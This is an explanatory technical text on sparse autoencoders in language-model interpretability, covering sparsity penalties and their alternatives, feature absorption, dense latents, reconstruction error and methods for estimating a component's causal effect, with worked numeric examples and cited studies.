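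In the normal means model, shrinkage lowered the total error because the measurements were noisy, but an SAE underestimates activations even when it could reconstruct the input perfectly. Every active latent loses the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share of their value. Suppose an output is the sum of one latent at 5 and twenty latents at 1. The strongest latent contributes 5 out of 25, or 20%. With λ = 1, each latent shrinks by 0.5, and the strongest contributes 4.5 out of 14.5, or 31%. An analysis based on the shrunken activations would make the output look sparser than it is.

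Multiplying all the activations by a constant afterwards does not restore the original proportions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add that rescaling may not be enough because an SAE trained with the L1 penalty can also learn worse directions.

### Selection rules that keep activations at full size

The L1 penalty affects both whether a latent is active and how large its activation is, but only the first requires a penalty. Three later designs separate the two effects in different ways.

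A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent: a gate, which determines whether the latent is active, and a magnitude, which gives its value if it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Since the penalty alone would close every gate, the loss also includes a term that trains the gate values to reconstruct x by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. With one latent, the gate settles at a − λ/2 and opens when that is positive, while the magnitude minimises (a − m)² and so equals a.

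A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, θ. It sets values below θ to zero and leaves values above θ unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of the latent's value. With a single latent of value a, keeping it adds λ to the loss and dropping it adds a², so the latent should be active when a exceeds √λ, a rule called hard thresholding.

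The number of active latents is hard to optimize because it changes in jumps. On almost any single input, a small change in the threshold θ switches nothing on or off, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to θ. Averaged over many inputs, however, the number of active latents falls smoothly as θ rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how fast it falls from inputs on which a latent's value is in a narrow window around θ. Training then raises θ if activations in the window improve the reconstruction by less than λ on average, and lowers it if they improve it by more.

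A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. It therefore needs no sparsity penalty that would shrink the activations it keeps.

| True value | L1 with ReLU, λ = 1 | Gated, λ = 1 | JumpReLU, λ = 1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 if among the k largest |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 if among the k largest |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 if among the k largest |

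Each design still needs an assumption about how many latents should be active. TopK makes the strongest assumption, since it uses exactly k latents for every token, whether a comma or a technical term. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. L1, gated and JumpReLU SAEs let the number vary between tokens, but the researcher controls the average, usually called L0, by choosing λ.

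The newer designs did better in comparisons from 2024. On three models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to reconstruct activations with similar accuracy. Because training a gated SAE can take 50% more compute, the L1 SAEs were given 50% more latents for a fair comparison. On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, JumpReLU SAEs consistently gave more accurate reconstructions than gated SAEs at the same L0, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. Human and automated raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable.

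### Choosing the number of active latents

These comparisons assume that a more accurate reconstruction at the same L0 means a better SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this assumption on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. They compared a trained BatchTopK SAE with one they built by hand from the true features, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the hand-built one 4.88, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction would have rejected the SAE with the true features.

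The trained SAE did better by mixing correlated features into the same latent. A simplified case shows how this helps. Suppose features A and B each have strength 1 when present, and B is present on 40% of inputs. The decoder's constant term can supply B's average of 0.4 on every input. Now suppose A's latent is active and the SAE has no room for B's. If B accompanies A 70% of the time, the best guess for B is 0.7, which is 0.3 more than the constant term supplies, so A's latent reduces the error by including 0.3 of B's direction. If B accompanies A only 10% of the time, A's latent does best by including −0.3 of it. A's latent should point purely at A only if the two features are unrelated.

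Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern in a smaller experiment with five features, two of them active on average. The first feature was correlated with the other four, which were not correlated with each other. They started the SAE at the correct solution and set L0 to 1.8, just below the true value of 2. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, so was the component. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry could contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". They also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct set of directions is not a local minimum of the expected error.

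Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but it did less damage than setting it too low. With 50 features, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the true features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully learn them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. Latents that contain pieces of the same features have directions that overlap more. On the artificial data, the average overlap between pairs of latents was smallest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can identify a labelled property of the text, also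 peaked near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measures makes it plausible that many SAEs are too sparse, but it does not establish 200 as the right number. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may be no single right number, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. JumpReLU may be less sensitive to the sparsity setting, because on the artificial data a wide range of λ gave an L0 close to the true one.

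If L0 is too low, an SAE can make a computation look sparser than it is. The list of active latents is then short partly because each one stands for several features.

### Splitting and absorption

Features that form a hierarchy cause a related problem. Suppose a network represents "mathematics" and "algebra" as two perpendicular directions. A text about algebra activates both with strength 1, and a text about geometry activates only "mathematics". An SAE with one latent per feature needs both latents to reconstruct the algebra text, so its L1 penalty is 2λ, ignoring shrinkage. If the "algebra" latent instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could reconstruct the algebra text by itself with an activation of √2, which would lower the penalty to about 1.41λ. The same change also lowers a penalty on the number of active latents, and it reduces reconstruction error under TopK when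 k is too small.

The "mathematics" latent is then active on geometry but not on algebra. Researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature. Absorption can mislead someone measuring effects, because ablating the "mathematics" latent on an algebra text would change nothing, even if the network relies on the mathematics direction there.

Splitting occurs when several specific latents replace one general latent, typically in a larger SAE. For example, a larger SAE might have separate latents for algebra, geometry and calculus instead of one for mathematics. If all three influence an output in the same way, we would attribute the output to one latent in the small SAE but to three in the larger one, or to a different one on each text.

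Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents fail to activate on inputs where they should, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model examples of text that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar texts, and checked whether the latent was active on those. In an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

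To rule out poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. The raters found 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of control texts that did activate the latent. Absorption is one possible cause of the misses, though the test cannot distinguish it from others. Fairly few latents were unreliable, but the researchers had excluded those that were rare or needed a long context, which made up most of the sample. Average reliability also fell as SAEs grew wider.

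Some newer designs build the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) assign each specific latent to a general one and allow it to be active only when the general one is. They also train the general latents to reconstruct the input as well as possible on their own, which encourages each specific latent to share a meaning with its general one. Co-occurrence alone does not guarantee a shared meaning. In one of their SAEs, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active, so a test based on co-occurrence classed the political latent as a special case of time. Tree SAEs matched or outperformed standard TopK SAEs on measures of splitting and absorption, but they also assume that features form a tree.

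### The geometry that each design assumes

So far, we have treated each feature as a single direction that is either present or absent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design can isolate only concepts with a particular geometric arrangement. They reason that for a latent to represent exactly one concept, it must be active on exactly the inputs that contain that concept, and the encoder limits the shapes that this set of inputs can take.

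A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so it is active for everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If three concepts correspond to values near 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, any latent that is active for the middle one is also active for one of its neighbours. TopK latents compete with each other, which allows more flexible boundaries that depend mainly on angle. But fixing k means assuming that every concept needs the same number of latents, and some concepts occupy more dimensions than others. In some language models, for example, the days of the week form a circle in two dimensions.

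Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for one concept. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on all of a concept's points and no others. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a concept that a flat boundary could separate from the others, and no more than about 0.5 on one that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five concepts occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger concepts.

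Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between the input and a learned point. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test. On a vision model's activations for ten types of image, its best latents matched the image classes more closely than the other designs' best latents did. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and the researchers don't present it as the best design in general.

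The experiments show that an SAE's design affects what it can find, but they are weaker evidence of how much a typical language-model SAE misses. The concepts in these tests were mutually exclusive, so each point belonged to only one cluster. Ordinary SAEs are meant for superposition, where an activation is a sum of many features present at once.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary of latents can represent a curved concept such as the circle of weekdays. A group of latents can span the plane that contains the circle, or separate latents can mark points along it. Representing Tuesday would take both latents if two span the plane, but only one if each of the seven days has its own latent, which would require a larger dictionary. The number of features involved in "Tuesday" therefore depends on the design of the SAE, even when the geometry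 is the same.

### Agreement between training runs

An SAE starts training with random weights. If its latents correspond to features of the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds should learn mostly the same latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two TopK SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

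Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

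Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. For TopK SAEs on the same Pythia model, they report a consistency of 0.80, but this is the average similarity of matched pairs, so it is not comparable with the 42% of pairs that passed a threshold. They also used half as many latents and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Common latents matched much more closely than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for latents active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens and 0.51 for those active fewer than 2.4 times.

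The choice of design also affects agreement between runs, but the results conflict. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent and L1 SAEs less consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with L1. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found L1 more consistent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and compared them with other designs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

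| SAE on GPT-2 | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Rarely active latents may explain part of the conflict. They were common in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs and lowered their average. Longer training makes latents more stable, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

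Latents that change between seeds could be noise, or they could be different ways of representing the same structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation using artificial data with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each latent for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs had found the same plane but divided it up differently.

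In GPT-2, the directions of unstable latents also covered a similar region of the activation space from one seed to the next. This evidence is weaker because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space's dimension, and even random regions of that size would overlap a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

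Unstable latents may not matter much for most outputs. They were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a rare but important behaviour could still depend on an unstable latent.

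The stable latents seem to reflect something the network learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, but many of the latents still scored as interpretable in automated ratings. A plausible description of a latent is therefore weaker evidence that the network learned a feature than the latent's reappearance in other training runs.

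A latent that reappears across seeds may still not match a single feature of the network, because SAEs trained with different seeds share the same loss and can make the same mistakes. The L1 SAEs in the table were the most stable but had the least accurate reconstructions. Among the TopK SAEs, a smaller k increased agreement, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, too small a k caused latents to mix correlated features. Those mixtures lower the reconstruction error, so many runs could agree on a latent that combines several of the network's features.

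## Features that are active on most inputs

SAE training favours latents that are active on few inputs, but some latents end up active on a large share of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly study Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the SAE for layer 25, the model's last layer, about a hundred latents are dense. They make up less than 1% of that SAE's latents, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

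Dense latents could be by-products of training that are of little use for understanding the network. Alternatively, they may represent information that matters on almost every token, such as the token's position in its sentence.

### Testing whether dense latents are artefacts

To distinguish these possibilities, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace that its dense latents span, which contains every combination of their directions. They removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have had as many as the original. It had almost none, while the control still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

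The experiment shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one is a feature. Suppose ten unrelated features have similar directions and each is present on 3% of tokens. A latent that responds to any of them would be active on about 26% of tokens. Removing its direction would remove most of the ten features, so a retrained SAE would have no dense latent there either. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features like this, but have no reliable way to identify these latents.

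Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it takes two latents to represent a quantity that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other by multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and used the highest product as the latent's score. A score near 1 means that the encoder and decoder directions of two latents are either both almost exactly opposite or both nearly identical, and they found no nearly identical pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and dense latents also had high scores in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Since each pair represents one direction, a count of dense latents can be up to twice the number of dense directions.

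An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. When several quantities are present on most tokens, a sparsity penalty does little to favour one set of axes over another, so a dense latent may be a mixture of two real quantities.

The number of dense latents also depends on the SAE's design. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more than gated SAEs. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes a change to the penalty that reduces their number. One reader objected that if these latents are axes of a dense subspace, splitting them into rarer ones could make the SAE less faithful to the model even as its interpretability scores improve. The retraining experiment supports this objection, at least for layer 25.

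Dense latents may not always split into rarer ones, even in a much larger dictionary. In an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the outputs of MLPs from their inputs instead of reconstructing a single activation. They found plausible interpretations for six of its ten densest latents, including ones for commas, newlines and words that carry content. They had expected such a large dictionary to split these. The dense latents did not form opposite pairs, so the pairing may result from reconstructing activations and not be a general property of dense features.

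### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma Scope into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

| Class | Test |
|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text |
| Context binding | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
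| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the logits least |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Part of speech predicts when it is active, with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most |

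The evidence for position latents comes from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. One latent that tracks distance from the start of a paragraph did not react when the researchers inserted newlines that only changed the formatting, so it seems to respond to real paragraph breaks. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are common before layer 10, while those that track the start of the text appear throughout the model.

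Context-binding latents are active over long runs of tokens, mostly in the middle layers, and their meaning seems to change from one text to another. In one text, a pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from its search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested the causal role of such pairs by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the most responsive pairs, this judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This suggests that the direction represents whichever topic is current, although the latents could also represent some abstract property that nobody has described.

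Nullspace latents are harder to interpret from the tokens on which they are active. They lie mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits, but they can still affect the model's confidence. Before computing the logits, the model divides the activation vector by its size. A large value in one of these directions increases that size, so the division shrinks the vector's other components and brings the logits closer together. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 88%, and halving both logits reduces this to 73%.

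Sun and colleagues found one such pair whose activity correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of uncertainty. Ablating the pair lowered the entropy, and the effect was much smaller when they held the divisor fixed, as this mechanism predicts. Ablating other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so being a nullspace latent doesn't explain what a latent does.

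Alphabet latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense. Some of the rest are specific to two-letter beginnings such as "br", probably because of feature splitting.

Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". They are most common in the first few layers, and many have an AUC of about 0.8. The last class is a pair of latents that together reconstruct most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. These two have no clear meaning, and changing the SAE's size or its average number of active latents did not remove them or add many more.

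The dense subspace changes with depth. It is similar across layers 0 to 4, different but stable across layers 10 to 22, and different again in the last few layers, where the number of dense latents rises. The classes of dense latents in early layers mostly represent the text so far, while those in late layers mostly adjust the output. In layer 25, nullspace latents make up about 40% of the dense latents and alphabet latents about 20%. Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents across the model.

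### How often a latent is active and how much it matters

As with massive activations, an output can have few causes even when some features are active on most inputs. The nullspace pair that adjusts confidence is active on a large share of tokens, but it forms a single direction, so an explanation of the model's entropy that relied mainly on this pair would be short. A position latent might matter for predicting a full stop but not for choosing between "is" and "are".

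Measurements of a latent's effect can mislead when one direction dominates the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models. Massive activations in these layers put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the first principal component. They set each latent to zero, ranked the latents by how much the model's prediction loss rose, and checked whether the top 50 reappeared in SAEs trained with other seeds. In the five most affected models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

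Latents can combine in many ways to reconstruct a dominant direction. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). One latent pointing along the first axis can reconstruct it with an activation of 10. Two latents at 45 degrees to that axis, one on each side, can also reconstruct it by contributing (5, 5) and (5, −5). Training a TopK SAE favours neither solution if both fit within its limit on active latents. But if a researcher ablates the first of the two latents, only (5, −5) remains, which contains a false signal of −5 along the second axis. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts of the latents' contributions outside the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from ablating whole latents. Much of the measured importance therefore came from disrupting the cancellation between latents.

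An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its activation is 10, while the two tilted latents' activations sum to about 14. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in all the models with the problem.

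Delisle and Tan's result can be reconciled with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents in GPT-2 matter less than stable ones, because Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility over the whole dictionary. Poor reproducibility is mainly a problem at the top of the importance ranking, where researchers look for strong causes. The latents responsible are not always dense, and in Llama 3.1 8B they are active almost only on the first token. The problem is unlikely to undermine much of Sun and colleagues' taxonomy, because Gemma 2 2B has a less dominant first component and 87% of its top 50 latents reappeared.

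### What a sparse dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, x − x̂, to see whether it has its own structure. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors. For each SAE, they used linear regression to fit a matrix that predicts the error from x, and tested it on held-out vectors. They called the predicted part "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

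A missing latent can produce error that is linear in the input. Suppose the input x is (a, b, c) and the SAE has no latent for the third coordinate. The error is (0, 0, c), which a fixed matrix can compute from x. Mistakes about which latents are active can produce nonlinear error. If a latent has a threshold of 1, a true value of 0.8 gives an error of 0.8, while a true value of 5 gives an error of zero. No fixed multiple of the true value gives both errors.

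The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was easier to predict, with linear regression explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Wider SAEs had less linear error, but in the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width increased with the average number of active latents held fixed. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, adding latents will not remove the error.

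Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that no small set of directions can represent. The error then has three sources:

- features for which the SAE has no latent
- the dense component
- mistakes in representing the features that it does have.

They suggest that linear error comes mostly from the first two and nonlinear error mostly from the third. To test this, they treated an SAE's output as a real activation, so that they knew its features, and added known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activation, and their estimate of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. The method did not work on sums of random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged like SAE latents.

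Other tests also suggest that the two kinds of error differ, though not by much. New SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained when trained on the linear error and 59% when trained on the nonlinear error. Latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability. Both kinds of error harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. A slower method of choosing activations for the same latents cut the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part.

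Later work supports the idea that some linear error consists of missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text alone. These SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. Training on one subject had apparently let them learn features that the general SAEs lacked.

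A wider SAE may not learn the missing features, because it can use its extra latents on features it already represents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs. In a language model, an SAE might similarly use many latents on a common curved feature instead of learning rare ones.

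The evidence for a dense component is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, describes it as a proposed explanation and reports that nobody has yet identified such a component in a trained model. Rare features can also produce nonlinear error, contrary to the simplest reading of the split. The matrix recovers a missing feature perfectly only if that feature's direction doesn't overlap with those of the other features, and superposition makes overlap unavoidable. Linear error doesn't prove that features are missing either, since a dense component can be linearly predictable.

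The size of the error is a poor guide to how much is missing. Variance gives little weight to rare features. A thousand features each active on one token in a million would together contribute only 0.1% as much squared activation as one equally strong feature that is always active, although each might determine the output when it appears. Variance also gives too much weight to a dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. The two measures of error typically differ by only 2% to 5% for the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs that Engels and colleagues used, so this problem has little effect on their results.

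Unexplained error can hide the cause of a particular output. In the same set of updates, Anthropic researchers tried to trace why a Claude Haiku model refused a request that spelled "bomb" letter by letter. They used an attribution graph, which links latents by their estimated effects on each other and includes nodes for the reconstruction error. The refusal depended on latents for harmful requests, but the inputs to those latents came largely from error nodes, so the graph could not show what had caused the refusal.

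## Measuring the effect of one component at a time

Attribution graphs can be misleading even when an SAE captures the whole activation, because the effects in them are estimates. Researchers have four main ways to measure or estimate the effect of a single component. These need very different amounts of compute, and their errors can change how many small effects a researcher finds.

### Direct ablation

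Let m(x) be the outcome on a prompt x, v a component's value on that prompt, and v′ the value that replaces it. Ablation then measures

effect = m(x, with v replaced by v′) − m(x)

Researchers call the method activation patching when v′ is the component's value on a contrasting prompt. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A component that detects nouns would have almost the same value on both prompts, so patching it or setting it to its mean would change little, even if the model needed it to choose a verb.

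*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B processes a 1,024-token prompt. Ablating each one would take a separate run of the model, so researchers use faster estimates to decide which components to ablate.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, proposed by Neel Nanda, multiplies the change in a component's value by a gradient, as in the earlier example of subject-verb agreement:

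effect ≈ (v′ − v) × ∂m/∂v

The method runs one forward pass on each prompt to record the values, and a single backward pass on the original prompt to compute the gradient, ∂m/∂v, for every component. The amount of computation hardly depends on how many components there are.

The estimate is accurate if the outcome changes in a straight line between v and v′. It can be far off if the outcome curves, as with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Ablating the input from z = 6 to z = 0 lowers the output from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975. But the slope at z = 6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates a drop of 0.015, or 3% of the true effect. This failure is called saturation. If the input goes from 0 to 6 instead, the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the estimate is a rise of 1.5, three times the true change.

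Attention layers often saturate. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from other tokens, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. Kramár and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, a prompt about which country Barcelona is in. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for later steps, corrected many of these errors with less computation than two extra forward passes.

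Normalisation, which rescales the activation vector before each layer, causes a different error. Suppose a step divides a vector by its length, and a researcher replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The first coordinate of the output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at (1, 0) predicts no change, because a small reduction in the input's first coordinate reduces the length by the same proportion. This problem is worse for large components, such as a whole residual stream vector, than for a single neuron, which barely affects the vector's length.

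### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with its average over all the values between v′ and v:

effect ≈ (v′ − v) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v

This formula is exact if only one component changes, because the average slope multiplied by the distance equals the total change. For the sigmoid, it gives a drop of 0.4975.

In practice, researchers average the gradient at a limited number of points, often ten. For the sigmoid, the points 0.6, 1.2, …, 6 give an estimate of 0.42, while the points 0, 0.6, …, 5.4 give 0.57. Arora and colleagues place their points the first way and Marks and colleagues the second, so their scores for the same saturated component could differ by a third.

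Ten points require ten backward passes instead of one. Components in different layers can't always share these passes, because changing an earlier component also changes the later ones, so the number of passes also grows with the depth of the model. This was practical for Marks and colleagues because they studied Pythia-70M, which has only six layers. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE latents but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

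### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, designed an estimator that costs as much as attribution patching but avoids some of its errors. It takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a prediction back to its inputs. The forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, the method treats three quantities as constants:

- the number that each normalisation step divides by
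- the factor σ(z) in activation functions such as SiLU, which computes z × σ(z)
- the attention weights.

Freezing the divisor corrects the estimate in the normalisation example to −1. Freezing σ(z) also improves estimates for neurons. At z = −1.28, SiLU has a value of −0.28 but a slope of almost zero, so attribution patching estimates that setting z to zero has almost no effect, while RelP gives the correct change of 0.28. For a single SiLU, RelP is exact when the replacement is zero, but not for other replacements. For example, changing z from 2 to −2 lowers the output by 2.0, but RelP estimates a drop of 3.5.

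Another rule, the half rule, applies where the model multiplies two activations together, as the gated MLPs in Llama models do. Suppose one component has the value 3 and supplies both factors. Ablating it to zero lowers the product from 9 to 0. The gradient is 6, so attribution patching gives 3 × 6 = 18, twice the true effect. The half rule divides the gradient by two and gives 9. But if the component supplies only one factor and the other is fixed at 3, the true effect is still 9 and the half rule gives 4.5. The rule makes the scores in each layer add up to the same total, but it isn't designed to make each score match the effect of ablation.

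Freezing the attention weights also means that a component gets a score of zero if it affects the outcome only by changing where a later head attends, however large that effect is.

| Method | Cost for a pair of prompts | Sigmoid, 6 replaced by 0 | SiLU, −1.28 replaced by 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ablation | One forward pass per component | −0.4975 | +0.28 |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes, one backward pass | −0.015 | 0.00 |
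| Integrated gradients | Ten or more backward passes | −0.4975 with an exact average | +0.28 with an exact average |
| RelP | Two forward passes, one backward pass | 0 if the sigmoid is an attention weight | +0.28 |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two fast methods, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" with the right name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's improvement over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs.

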